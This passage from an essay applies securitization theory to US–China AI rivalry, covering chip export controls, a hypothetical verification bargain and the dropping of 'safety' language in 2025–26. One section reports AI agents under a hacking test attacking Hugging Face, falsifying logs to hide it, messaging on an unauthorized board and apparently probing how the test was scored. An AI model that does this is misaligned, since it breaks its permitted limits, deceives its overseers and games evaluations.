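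Hansen's other example is the border between Denmark and Germany. Danes and Germans fought over the duchy of Schleswig in 1848–50 and again in 1864, when Denmark lost it to Prussia and Austria. In 1866 Prussia promised the northern part a vote but never held one. A vote finally took place in 1920, after Germany's defeat in the First World War. About three quarters of voters in the northern zone chose Denmark, and about four fifths in the zone to its south chose Germany. The border has run between the two zones ever since.

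The dispute took longer to settle than Hansen's brief account suggests. The 1920 vote decided where the border ran, but in the 1930s many in the German minority in Denmark supported the Nazis and demanded that it move north. The status of the minorities on either side remained unsettled until 1955, when the Danish and West German governments issued matching declarations on their rights.

Weakness on one side did much to produce both settlements. Germany accepted the vote because it had lost a war. The Soviet Union was spending so heavily on arms that military goods made up over 60% of its engineering output in the 1980s. Its foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, later recalled deciding with Gorbachev "to find common ground with the Americans at any cost". Hansen accepts that rearticulation can come from weakness or pressure as well as persuasion. The precedents are less encouraging for AI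 because neither Washington nor Beijing is now weak enough to need a settlement on any terms.

### What Washington and Beijing hold against each other

American officials complain that China's armed forces benefit from American chips, that Chinese companies copy American models, and that the United States could lose its lead.

The military complaint was the stated reason for the first chip controls. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* counters that the companies building China's most advanced models are civilian and have little or no connection to the military. Even if that is right, it wouldn't reassure the Pentagon much, because Chinese developers publish many of their models for anyone to download, including the Chinese military.

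The complaint about copying mostly concerns *distillation*, in which a developer sends a rival's model a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Bessent threatened sanctions for this practice in July.

The fear of losing the lead is the broadest complaint and the one senators put most strongly. At a Senate Banking Committee hearing on export controls on December 3, 2026, Tim Scott, the committee's Republican chairman, said that "losing this race is not an option" and that American "sovereignty and dominance for generations to come" depended on winning (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Secretary of State Marco Rubio had told another committee in June that the lead "has to be sustained" (Head Topics, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang urges Congress to allow some chip sales*).

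Beijing complains that the United States is trying to contain it, mainly by denying it chips. When Washington tightened its chip rules in November 2026, China's Commerce Ministry promised to defend the country's "sovereignty, security, and development interests", according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Martin Lau, president of the Chinese technology company Tencent, said the rule "sets everyone back in China", as The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* reported.

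Neither government has published the terms on which it would drop these complaints. The following answers are inferences from what officials have said.

| Complaint | What would settle it |
|---|---|
| China's military benefits from American chips | China accepts checks on who uses the chips, or both militaries accept the same limits on AI weapons |
| Chinese companies copy American models | Chinese regulators punish covert copying, and American companies can bring cases to them |
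| The United States could lose its lead | American leaders come to believe that their country would be safe without a large lead |
| The United States is containing China | Washington stops treating Chinese progress in AI as a reason for new restrictions |
| China cannot get the chips it needs | Washington licenses chips under published rules that it cannot change overnight |

Copying is the easiest of these to settle, since governments have long handled disputes over intellectual property through courts and trade talks. The American desire for a lead is the hardest, because whatever keeps the United States comfortably ahead also keeps China behind, and Beijing already complains of containment. Two countries can't divide a lead the way Sweden and the Soviet Union could divide a stretch of sea. A settlement would have to address why Americans want a lead, which is partly that they fear being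 at the mercy of a rival with much stronger AI.

### Chips as trade goods

The Trump administration has come closest to desecuritizing chips by allowing companies to sell them to China. In April 2025 it banned exports of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China to comply with earlier controls. By August it had agreed to let Nvidia and its competitor AMD sell chips there in exchange for 15% of the revenue. The Los Angeles Times' *Why is Nvidia's CEO lobbying Republicans on AI chip sales to China?* (2025) describes the deal as unusual and says it divided Congress. In December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell the much more powerful H200.

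The Commerce Department turned this announcement into a rule in January 2026. Officials had previously presumed that they would refuse a license for such a chip, but the rule required them to judge each application on its merits. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions. A company could ship to China no more than half the quantity it shipped to American customers, an independent US laboratory had to test the chips, and buyers had to follow screening procedures. The chips also had to pass through the United States, which charged a 25% tariff on them.

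The H200 export policy was handled like ordinary politics in some ways, with the government publishing its criteria, companies lobbying, and senators arguing in public. But the reasoning was still largely about the rivalry. According to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*, officials seem to have concluded that selling the H200 while withholding newer chips could slow China's push for technological independence and still preserve the American lead. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, likewise argues that sales would make China dependent on American technology, whereas a ban would drive it to build its own. This is a good argument for persuading American senators, but it also gives Beijing a reason not to buy the chips.

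Beijing mostly did not let Chinese companies buy H200s. Around 600,000 of the chips ended up in Hong Kong, pending permission to enter mainland China, while several large internet companies obtained about 10,000 each. Nvidia told American regulators in August that the Chinese government had restricted the sales. Nvidia still earned $2.4 billion from licensed chips of the H200's generation in the quarter that ended in October, though Financial Express cautions that this figure also covers other products. In November the company stopped shipping these chips to China and did not explain why.

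By then both parties in Washington were also arguing for stricter controls, citing an American investigation into an Nvidia customer for smuggling chips to China. Six senators had already introduced a bill in December 2025 to block sales of more powerful chips for at least 30 months. One of them, Pete Ricketts, called denying China the best chips "essential to our national security" (Korea JoongAng Daily, *Congress moves to limit advanced chip exports to China*, 2025). A year later, a similar bill, the AI Overwatch Act, reached the final negotiations over the annual defense budget. It would bar sales of Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months.

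Trump told Fox News in November 2026 that he would let Nvidia sell Blackwells to China "in two years or three years", when American companies had something better. He called the H200s "semi-obsolete". The Straits Times' *Trump suggests US can sell Blackwell chips to China in future* notes that his term ends in January 2029, so he may not be the one to decide.

If Trump's remark became a published rule, it would partly address one of Beijing's complaints, because Chinese companies could plan around a known delay. It would not address the complaint about containment, since the United States would sell each chip only once it no longer mattered much. The sales of 2025 and 2026 were paid exceptions to the controls. They are not rearticulation, because the reasons for the controls and the reasons for resenting them remained.

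### Disputing the threat

A different approach is to deny that AI calls for emergency measures. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make this case in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to transform society over decades, roughly as electricity and the internet did, because people and institutions change how they work slowly. They discuss accidents, arms races, misuse and systems that pursue the wrong goals, but think the best general protection is *resilience*, a society's ability to absorb many kinds of harm. They also argue that drastic measures designed for superintelligent AI would make things worse if AI turned out to be normal.

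The argument also bears on export controls. In a later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, the institute contrasts resilience with nonproliferation, the attempt to keep dangerous AI out of the wrong hands. The essay calls nonproliferation brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint, while resilience spreads defenses across society. It argues that resilience mainly requires governments to get better at normal policymaking, and warns that those that don't may have to take extraordinary measures later. This is close to the Copenhagen School's preference for politics over security, though the essay's reasons are practical.

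The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims, including that advanced AI will spread slowly once it exists, and expects a profound jump in capabilities within two to ten years. This disagreement affects how much the US or China would gain from being ahead. If AI spreads slowly, a months-long lead in building models gives a country little power over its rivals. The same lead might be decisive if a model can quickly do the work of a large research staff or a cyber command.

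Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right, their argument doesn't settle any grievance, such as that of a Chinese company that can't buy chips or an American one whose model a competitor has copied. Their forecast of slow adoption is also unlikely to persuade a senator who is convinced that the race will decide who dominates the century. Their argument could still help a settlement, since governments find it easier to compromise over a normal technology than over one they think will decide their survival.

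### Development under the United Nations

China's government takes AI out of security in its own way, by presenting it as a question of development. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, it said all countries had an equal right to develop and use AI, and objected to technological monopolies and to unilateral measures that disrupt the supply of AI technology. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted, without a vote, a Chinese resolution on helping poorer countries build their capacity in AI. A year later Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organization and warned that the technology could become exclusive to a few countries and companies.

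The proposal resembles rearticulation more than the chip sales do, because it starts from a grievance and offers a remedy. In its framing, a chip ban is one case of rich countries keeping technology from poor ones, and the remedy is shared training, infrastructure and a say for every government. This framing is also convenient for Beijing because it makes China's own complaint about chips look like everyone's. Many poorer countries have their own good reasons to support the proposal, since they have few chips, few engineers and little influence over the leading companies.

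But the remedy doesn't address anything on Washington's list. The 2024 resolution covers only nonmilitary AI, so it leaves out weapons. Nobody has explained how an organization for building capacity would stop covert copying, and wider access to advanced AI would reduce the American lead. Washington did support UN work on AI when it could set the terms. In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, which China cosponsored. In September 2025 President Trump's science adviser told the Security Council that the United States totally rejected centralized international control of AI.

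The development framing might achieve more as one side of an exchange. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compared five international arrangements for technologies with both civilian and military uses. It found that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the body that enforces the ban on chemical weapons both help members with peaceful uses in return for accepting inspections. China's proposal offers such help without inspections.

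### A hypothetical bargain

Suppose that Washington and Beijing tried such an exchange with each other. The following bargain is hypothetical, and neither government has proposed it.

The United States and China would both bar their companies from a few dangerous activities, such as letting AI systems train their own successors without human approval, or releasing a model that had failed agreed tests for helping people make biological weapons. Each would let the other check that large computing sites kept to these limits. In return, Washington would license a fixed number of advanced chips for China each year under published rules, and could suspend the licenses only after raising a violation in a joint commission.

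Washington would need to know where the chips were, what the large sites were doing with them, and whether there were sites it didn't know about. It can't be sure of any of these. Huang told the Senate in December that he believed smugglers were getting Nvidia chips into China, according to The Straits Times' *Takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's grilling by US senators*. The Indian Express describes a study that found numerical patterns in leading Chinese models suggesting that developers had trained them on banned Blackwells.

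Selling chips legally might make the checking easier. A company that can count on a legal supply has less reason to buy from smugglers, and an inspector has a better chance of accounting for documented chips. Tom's Guide's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang grilled by Congress over AI chip smuggling* describes an Nvidia technology called Fleet Intelligence that is supposed to help detect diverted chips. Inspectors would also have to count the chips that Huawei and other Chinese companies make, since a developer could use those for work the agreement prohibited.

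Beijing would have to check that American laboratories obeyed the same limits, and that American tracking equipment did nothing except track. Hidden functions in that equipment are a serious concern. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chip could be located or shut down from abroad. Nvidia denied that it could. So the agreement probably couldn't rely on a tool controlled by one American company for inspections in China.

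*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) examined what rivals risk when they work together on AI safety. Joint research might make AI more capable in general, help the rival catch up, reveal secrets, or give someone a chance to do damage, for example by hiding a backdoor in software the two sides built together. Tests of a model's knowledge of nuclear or biological weapons are awkward to share because they contain sensitive information. Research on verification methods and shared protocols looked more suitable for rivals to do together. This is encouraging for the bargain, which needs both, but it doesn't show that the methods already work.

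There are Cold War precedents for verifying compliance without learning a rival's secrets. Under the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), American and Soviet inspectors were to watch certain factories around the clock and examine any vehicle large enough to carry a missile, as Wasil and colleagues describe. They did not need to see the missile's design. For AI, the equivalent would be a way to confirm that a data center had run only the work its owner declared, without copying the model or the data. This is harder than inspecting a vehicle, because the same chips can run both permitted and forbidden jobs.

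Without such methods, countries can violate a ban in secret. The ban on biological weapons provided for no inspections, and the Soviet Union ran a secret program until defectors exposed it. The United States later rejected a proposed verification system, partly because inspectors might have learned its companies' commercial secrets. AI companies guard their secrets at least as closely, so American companies could well resist inspections before the Chinese government does.

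Beijing would also have to trust the United States to keep supplying the chips, and no inspector can verify what a future president or Congress will do. The closest precedent is the 2015 Iran nuclear deal, in which Iran accepted limits on its nuclear program and extensive inspections in exchange for the lifting of economic sanctions. The United States withdrew in 2018 and restored its sanctions while the IAEA was still reporting that Iran was complying. Iran then gradually stopped complying, and in June 2025 the United States bombed its nuclear sites. Whatever the deal's merits, this sequence is discouraging for a government considering a similar exchange.

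Making the exchange in small steps would reduce this problem, because neither side would give up much before getting something back. Congress could also write the licensing rules into law, which a president would find harder to reverse than a regulation. That seems unlikely while the bills now advancing would tighten the controls.

Offering chips may also no longer win many concessions from Beijing. It left 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong, so it is evidently willing to go without some American hardware to support its own industry. Tencent's complaint suggests that Chinese companies are less willing, so Beijing may still value newer chips or the machines for making them. But if Chinese chips keep improving, the offer will become less valuable each year.

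Even if the bargain worked, it would settle only part of the dispute. It would give China a predictable supply of chips and reduce each side's fear that the other was building something uncontrollable. It would do little about military use, and the two countries would still compete for the lead in AI. As in the Arctic after 1987, the settled parts would move into ordinary politics while the military rivalry continued.

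### Reopened and hidden grievances

The first of Hansen's two objections to rearticulation is that nobody can declare a conflict settled for good, because politicians can always bring up the past again. The agreements that Wasil and colleagues studied offer plenty of evidence for this. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, had been in force for more than a decade when Russia suspended its participation in 2023, citing Western support for Ukraine. The quarrel had not arisen from the treaty, which expired in February 2026.

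Murmansk shows how a settlement can become a grievance. Panikar and colleagues, who work at Russian universities, welcome the civilian cooperation that followed the speech, but write that the Soviet leadership often harmed the national interest by making one-sided concessions, and they cite the division of the Baltic as one example. A deal that one side makes out of weakness is easier for its successors to resent. If China accepted an AI agreement only because it was short of chips, Chinese nationalists could see the agreement as a one-sided concession once the shortage ended.

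A settlement can be useful without being final. The United States and Russia had disputes over the first START treaty and resolved them through diplomats and a commission that met several times a year. An AI agreement would need a similar process even more, because a limit that makes sense for one generation of chips may be meaningless for the next.

Hansen's second objection is that a supposed settlement may leave the original grievance untouched, in which case it is closer to silencing. This objection also applies to people outside the agreement. In 2008 the five states around the Arctic Ocean agreed to settle their overlapping claims to the seabed through law and geology. The Arctic Institute's *Desecuritization as Displacement of Controversy* presents this as desecuritization that moved the controversy elsewhere. The states had less reason to quarrel with one another, but Indigenous peoples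 could still ask what right the states had to divide the region.

A bargain over chips could leave out other countries in the same way. According to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, the American rule of November 2026 requires licenses for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil because Chinese companies rent computing power there. If Washington and Beijing agreed on how many chips China could have, they might also decide what business data center owners in those countries could do, without consulting them.

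A settlement differs from silencing in that people who are still unhappy have somewhere to complain. In Schleswig, Germany's Danish minority has its own schools and its own party, which is exempt from the usual 5% threshold for entering parliament. In 2021 the party won a seat in the Bundestag for the first time in decades. Its member can object to how Germany treats the minority without anyone in Berlin taking the objection as a claim on the border.

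## Silencing, or how AI risk drops out of discussion

Hansen uses "silencing" for cases where officials stop mentioning an issue, or stop counting the people it affects, and nobody debates it afterward. The issue is then no longer treated as a security matter, even though there has been no settlement, new enemy or understanding between rivals. A president who calls AI risk a hoax hasn't silenced anyone if his critics can still answer him on television. The term is easy to misuse as an accusation because Hansen's main example is a wrong done to people who had little say in it.

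### Who counted as a soldier in Sierra Leone

Hansen takes this form from Megan MacKenzie's study of women who fought in Sierra Leone's civil war, which ended in 2002. About 75,000 fighters went through a program that collected their weapons and was meant to return them to civilian life. *Transitional Justice and DDR* (2009), a case study by the International Center for Transitional Justice, reports that former fighters got $150 in cash and could register for training in a trade, schooling, farm work or a job placement. Most of the women who had fought got none of this.

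*Reconstructing Women?*, an early version of MacKenzie's study, draws on interviews with 25 women who had been with the armed groups. All 25 called themselves former soldiers, and 19 said they had taken an active part in combat. Aid agencies called such women camp followers, abductees and sex slaves, among other names. A senior UNICEF official spoke to MacKenzie about them for an hour without using the word "soldier". Men who had cleaned or carried messages for an armed group counted as soldiers, but women who had done the same work did not.

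The names reflected what the agencies feared. They worried that idle women would turn to prostitution and that idle young men would start another war, so they saw teaching men a trade as part of keeping the peace. In the terms of MacKenzie's 2009 article, the agencies securitized men after the war and desecuritized women, whose reintegration they treated as a social concern and a return to normal. For many women, this meant marriage, and some organizations encouraged them to marry the men who had raped them.

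ICTJ gives further reasons why so few women took part. In the first two of the program's three phases, a group of fighters could not qualify by sharing a single gun, and commanders often made women hand their weapons to men. Some women stayed away because they feared abuse in the camps or the stigma of having served. These reasons are compatible with MacKenzie's argument, since a rule that treats a gun as proof of soldiering already rests on a good many assumptions about who soldiers are. But giving the women a better name would not, alone, have gotten them into the program.

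The two accounts also disagree about how many women the program disarmed. MacKenzie's early paper estimates 24,000, while ICTJ cites a United Nations count of 4,751. The lower figure is more plausible. 24,000 women would have been almost a third of all participants, close to the share that MacKenzie thinks served in the armed groups, so there would have been little exclusion to explain.

The women who missed out lost money and training, but perhaps not acceptance at home. ICTJ cites a 2005 study of 1,043 former fighters, which found that the program had little effect on how well people reintegrated and that their armed group's treatment of local civilians mattered much more. The agencies may also have misjudged where the danger lay. Inclusive Security's *From Combat to Community* reports that many female ex-combatants returned to violence to survive.

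### Why silence strains the theory

Securitization theory focuses on what people say, so it is poorly suited to studying silence. Hansen points out in *Reconstructing desecuritisation* that the theory has no method for finding even the long-established security practices that nobody defends aloud any more.

Hansen also points out that most things are absent from security talk because nobody ever thought of them as security matters. If absence alone counted as desecuritization, the concept would cover even the opening hours of public libraries and would be useless. She argues that the women in Sierra Leone are a different case because during the war they belonged to the category of combatants, which people treated as a danger, and afterward someone took them out of it. Silencing therefore requires an earlier securitization and an act of removal.

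Even then, Hansen is not sure that ordinary politics would have helped these women. In the theory, politics is bargaining and persuasion among people who can already get others to listen, and these women could not.

Rita Floyd found a case closer to AI policy. The Clinton administration treated environmental problems as a concern of the Defense Department. Under George W. Bush, they lost this status without moving into public debate. Hansen thinks this rarely happens, because people do not easily forget a threat that officials have announced publicly.

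It is doubtful whether the AI hazard was ever securitized, as desecuritization requires, because governments had mostly answered the scientists' warnings with ordinary policy. So if the hazard dropped out of discussion in 2025, the warning that disappeared was largely one that governments had only half accepted.

### The words that disappeared in 2025

In November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England. They warned that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". France hosted the third summit in the series in February 2025 and called it the AI Action Summit.

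About 60 countries, including China, signed the Paris statement. It covers access to AI, jobs, energy use and competition. A short passage on trust and safety praises the earlier summits and mentions risks to the integrity of information, but does not mention catastrophe. The drafters left it out without arguing that it had become less likely, and this omission is closer to silencing than anything else at the summit.

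At the Paris AI Action Summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that hand-wringing about safety would not win the future. He also argued that large companies ask for safety rules partly to keep out competitors. This was open disagreement rather than silencing, because Vance named the position he rejected and gave reasons that others could dispute. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, publicly called the summit a missed opportunity.

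The United States and Britain did not sign the statement. Britain complained that it did not deal adequately with national security. Delegates also had the first *International AI Safety Report*, which governments had commissioned at Bletchley and which had come out less than two weeks earlier. The report discussed loss of control at length. Anyone in Paris could still discuss AI risk, even if the hosts had stopped encouraging it.

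In March, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which housed the American safety institute, sent the institute's outside research partners a revised agreement. Will Knight reported in *Wired* that the agreement no longer listed "AI safety", "responsible AI" or "AI fairness" among the skills expected of partners, and that the agency asked them to prioritize reducing "ideological bias". Because the agency could make these changes in a contract without defending them in public, the label of silencing fits them better than it fits Vance's speech.

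The institute went on testing models for dangerous abilities, but the new agreement no longer encouraged work on models that discriminate by race, gender, age or wealth, as the old one had. Fairness had never been a security issue, so by Hansen's test its removal cannot count as desecuritization. This is awkward for the theory, because fairness disappeared more completely than any other subject.

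The third change came in December 2025, when the international network of national institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network had formed a year earlier with ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan, Kenya and the European Union, but not China. As with the British and American institutes, the new name dropped "safety" while the testing of advanced models continued. "Measurement" is a duller word than "safety", but the members can still measure a model's ability to deceive its developers. Whether they keep publishing unwelcome results will be better evidence of silencing than the change of name.

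### How long the quiet lasted

Any silence was mostly confined to the federal executive. In September 2025, California passed a law requiring the largest AI developers to publish their plans for catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents. In December, Trump signed an order against state AI laws. Lautier writes in *Trump veut bien des garde-fous pour l'IA*, a column on a French technology site, that the order directs the Justice Department to challenge laws like California's in court and asks Trump's AI adviser to draft a single federal law to replace them.

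This order could have silenced the issue more effectively than any change of name, because it threatened the legislatures where people were bargaining over AI risk. A federal law would have moved that bargaining to Congress, but no such law existed as of November 2026.

The executive branch ended its own silence on AI risk by May 2026, when Bessent began talking about keeping powerful models away from criminals and terrorists. Officials had already published safety research in the fifteen months since Vance's speech.

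Then, in July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that runs a website where developers share AI models. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking skills. VOA, citing Reuters, reports that nearly 700 agents took part and that they tried to conceal the attack by falsifying logs. METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized board. The agents seemed to have attacked mainly to find out how the test was scored.

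The public learned of the attack because its victim, Hugging Face, disclosed it on July 16. Four days later, OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible. If the agents had broken into one of OpenAI's own systems instead, the company could have kept the attack secret.

The attack's role in bringing the AI hazard back into politics is harder to judge. Salon's *“Hoax”: Trump dismisses AI concerns among bipartisan calls for regulation* (2026) traces the alarm of that September partly to reports of hacking by swarms of AI agents and reports that Anthropic had blocked the use of its tools to develop biological weapons. Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned as a researcher at Anthropic, was also warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. AI was already an election issue for more ordinary reasons. ABC7's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026), an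 Associated Press report, mentions farmland, water supplies and electricity bills.

The attack probably had a clearer effect on the talks with China. In May the two governments were discussing people who might misuse a model, but the incident channel they agreed on in September would probably deal with agents that attack without being told to. Incidents like this seem to change which risks officials worry about more than whether they worry.

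### Hoaxes, guardrails and fearmongering

Trump's remarks that September look like an attempt to end discussion of AI risk. On September 14, two days after Amodei called for slower development, Trump wrote that the idea of AI destroying humanity was a "HOAX". The Journal's *Trump dismisses AI fears as a 'hoax'* quotes him saying that the only guardrail AI needed was "a strong and smart (High IQ!) president". In the same posts, he said that the government already had tremendous power over AI companies and had stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things.

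By Hansen's reasoning, such an announcement cannot stop AI from being a security issue. Trump's version makes the reason unusually clear because he offered his own judgment as the safeguard.

It was not silencing either, because too many people answered. Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, had just called the matter a "top priority" for himself and Congress. Hakeem Jeffries, the leading House Democrat, wanted to slow development down. Senator Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, who agree on little else, were about to hold a joint event for human control of AI. CBN's *'Whole Thing Is a Hoax'* mentions a bill with support in both parties, the AI Kill Switch Act. But ABC7 notes that neither Johnson nor Jeffries offered concrete steps, and that even narrow AI bills had failed for years.

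Part of Trump's argument targeted the speakers more than their claims. He called the opposition to AI and data centers a "SICK conspiracy" and said that only China was happy about it. If such charges are widely believed, people may keep quiet about the AI hazard to avoid looking disloyal. Talk of the rivalry with China would then silence discussion of the hazard without any official forbidding it. There is little sign that this happened in 2026, but junior officials who kept quiet for this reason would leave little evidence.

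In November, just after the Republicans lost both houses of Congress, Trump sounded more flexible in an interview with Ross Douthat for CBS's *60 Minutes*. *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026) quotes him saying "I don't mind guardrails", so long as they did not put the country in "a deep second position" behind China. According to Lautier, he said he would "absolutely" work with Democrats on AI safety, but also that the danger was less real than people claimed and that the Justice Department could manage it.

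This was a smaller change than the headlines suggest. On September 13 Trump had already said "we can put guardrails", and in a phone call the next day he again called AI fears a hoax but added that "we have to be a little bit careful". In both months he accepted some safeguards in principle, doubted the hazard and put the race first. The main difference in November was that he would soon face a Congress run by Democrats, who could hold hearings and issue subpoenas. In CBS News' *60 Minutes Transcript* (2026), he blamed the defeat chiefly on the war with Iran, so the result is hard to read as voters' judgment on AI. But the election gave people who worry about the AI hazard more power to keep it under discussion.

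Chinese officials have their own version of the hoax argument, often accusing Washington of stirring up fear of Chinese technology. When several governments barred the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek from official devices in early 2025, China's foreign ministry objected that they were stretching national security too far. This too is open disagreement, and it mostly concerns the rivalry threat. A government can consistently say that foreigners exaggerate the danger from China and that AI itself is dangerous.

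The complaint would amount to silencing if Beijing used it to end discussion of the AI hazard at home, but Chinese officials still discuss the hazard. A national AI safety framework that China published in September 2025 includes the risk of losing control of AI, and Xi raised human control himself in Shenzhen. Trump's claim to Douthat that China "has no guardrails" is wrong, because China has regulated public chatbots since 2023. The state could still silence citizens, however. If an engineer at a Chinese laboratory resigned and published a warning like Coxon's, censors could remove it before anyone abroad read it. Outsiders would then see officials discussing the hazard while the public appeared to have no opinion about it.

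### People who are missing from the talks

People can be missing from the discussion even when an issue comes up often. Officials in Sierra Leone, for example, talked constantly about reintegrating soldiers but left out many of the women. Two finance officials and their staffs run the US–China dialogue, so nearly everyone is absent from it. By Hansen's test, though, the only people silenced are those whom someone had earlier presented as threatened, or as part of a threat, and then dropped.

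Workers' absence from the US–China talks may be unwise, but it isn't desecuritization, because governments have not treated job losses from AI as a threat to survival that justifies emergency measures. Many people do fear losing their jobs to AI, and former President Barack Obama urged Democrats in September to plan for where job losses would hit. But the published plans for the talks cover testing and incidents and leave employment to domestic politics, where workers have votes in the United States but much less influence in China.

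Some of the countries under the chip rule of November 2026 come closer to being silenced. Singapore, Indonesia and Brazil signed the Bletchley declaration, which presented AI as a possible danger to people everywhere. The chip rule treats the same countries as places where Chinese companies might rent computing power. Officials have reclassified them from people at risk to possible sources of risk, much as aid agencies in Sierra Leone reclassified women. The comparison is limited because these governments can complain at the United Nations, and they did not lose anything that an emergency program had promised them.

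Australia's absence from the channel that Washington and Beijing are building for AI incidents is stranger, because an OpenAI agent has already broken into one of its government's data portals. As an American ally, Australia can presumably call Washington, but a country on worse terms with both powers might learn from the news that an agent had entered its hospitals' computers.

Taiwan is the clearest case of a place that people already describe as threatened, and it makes most of the world's advanced chips. Its absence from US–China talks has little to do with AI, since Beijing does not accept Taiwan as a separate party to anything. But a US–China understanding about chips could affect Taiwan's safety more than anyone else's.

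### A time-out for the evaluators

Hansen also considers when depoliticizing an issue through silence might help. Suppose, she writes, that governments have treated people with HIV/AIDS as a security problem, and that researchers then find an affordable cure. Managing the disease becomes a routine job for health officials. If parliament stops debating it, the budget is safer, and politicians have fewer chances to turn the patients into a threat again. Hansen calls this a "strategic time-out", and it suits an issue that people start treating as an emergency again whenever they discuss it.

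An American or Chinese official who mentions a shared danger from AI in public will soon be asked who is winning. Specialists who test AI models could avoid much of this, because they could agree on how to check whether a model can copy itself to another computer, or on what a log should record after an agent escapes, without asking either president to concede anything. Paul Triolo told VOA that a US–China incident channel would probably need its own technical staff, who could work through existing safety institutions. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thought the realistic first step was a conversation about how each country sees the risks.

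On this view, a name like "Measurement, Evaluation and Science" helps because it gives politicians little to attack, so the tests can go on. The work that Washington and Beijing have discussed, such as exchanging testing methods, also depends more on technicians than on speeches. This is a reasonable argument for keeping some of the work quiet, and probably the best one available while each government's public statements are mostly about the AI race.

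But Hansen's example depends on a cure. Nobody has found a reliable way to make advanced AI systems do what their developers intend, so evaluators can only measure the danger. Once they find that a model helps with biological weapons, somebody has to decide whether to delay it and whether to tell the other government. Leaving that decision to technicians turns a political choice into an administrative one. Hansen cites a similar warning from Stefan Elbe, who studies the politics of disease, that treating an illness as a technical matter may be as problematic as treating it openly as a security threat.

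Work done out of public view is also easier to cut, because an agency that the public barely knows has few defenders when its money runs out. In Hansen's example, obscurity helps because the health ministry already has a budget that nobody wants to reopen. Obscurity did not protect the American institute from the staff cuts of 2025. Hansen also doesn't say who would end a time-out. A time-out on AI would need a date or an event that returns the subject to public debate, such as a yearly report to Congress.

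Hansen's own counterexample is Yugoslavia. During the Second World War, Serbian and Croatian forces committed massacres, and the postwar state suppressed discussion of them as crimes by one people against the other. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, nationalist politicians brought the massacres back into public debate as proof that the other side was dangerous. Hansen argues that the silence left these politicians with material they could use to rally an audience. She rejects the idea that old hatreds had simply survived beneath the silence, because it treats Serbs and Croats as having fixed identities. The economy and the ambitions of particular leaders also did much to cause the wars that followed.

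The dispute over the death toll at Jasenovac, a concentration camp run by Croatia's wartime fascist government, shows how this worked. Serbian nationalists said that at least 700,000 people had died there. Franjo Tuđman, who became Croatia's president, put the number in the tens of thousands. The camp's memorial has since identified about 83,000 victims by name. Decades without free research and debate had made it easier for politicians on each side to choose a figure that suited them.

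Secret AI incidents could leave the same kind of material behind. Suppose an American AI agent damages a Chinese power company's computers and the two governments settle the matter privately. If the story leaks five years later, during a crisis over Taiwan, a Chinese official could call it a deliberate attack that Beijing had been too weak to admit, and an American official could deny that it ever happened. The technicians who knew what had happened might have no records they were free to show. Evaluators can work out of public view without creating this risk if their governments agree beforehand to publish an account of each incident after a fixed delay.

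## Which forms could end emergency politics and keep AI risk on the agenda

The case for desecuritizing the AI rivalry between the United States and China runs as follows:

1. Treating the rivalry as an emergency makes it costlier for the two governments to cooperate on AI.
2. They can't control some AI hazards without cooperating.
3. At least one form of desecuritization lowers that cost without ending work on the hazards.
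4. They should therefore prefer that form to continued emergency politics.

The conclusion doesn't quite follow, because a government might lose something more valuable by ending its emergency measures, such as a military advantage that deters war. Defenders of the chip controls tend to believe it would. A fair test of the argument has to include this possibility.

### How the race makes cooperation costlier

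An official who shares information with a rival risks looking naive or disloyal, and talk of a race increases that risk. Tsinghua CISS argues that when governments treat AI as a competition to win, speed becomes the priority and sharing information becomes politically sensitive. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that the race narrative also discourages regulation within each country and reduces international initiatives to "toothless statements of principle". One of its examples is Senator Ted Cruz, who said in 2025 that the way to beat China was to innovate faster, without European-style rules for developers.

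These arguments rest on examples and don't measure the harm. The Tsinghua center is also in China, which would gain if Washington stopped treating AI as a contest. But the pattern of contacts between the two countries is consistent with the arguments. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* notes that in March 2026 researchers from the Safe AI Forum, an American organization, met Chinese scholars at Fudan University to compare their countries' rules for the most advanced AI. It adds that cooperation on policy did not survive the political freeze. The rivalry seems to have hindered officials more than researchers, as one would expect if the harm is mainly political.

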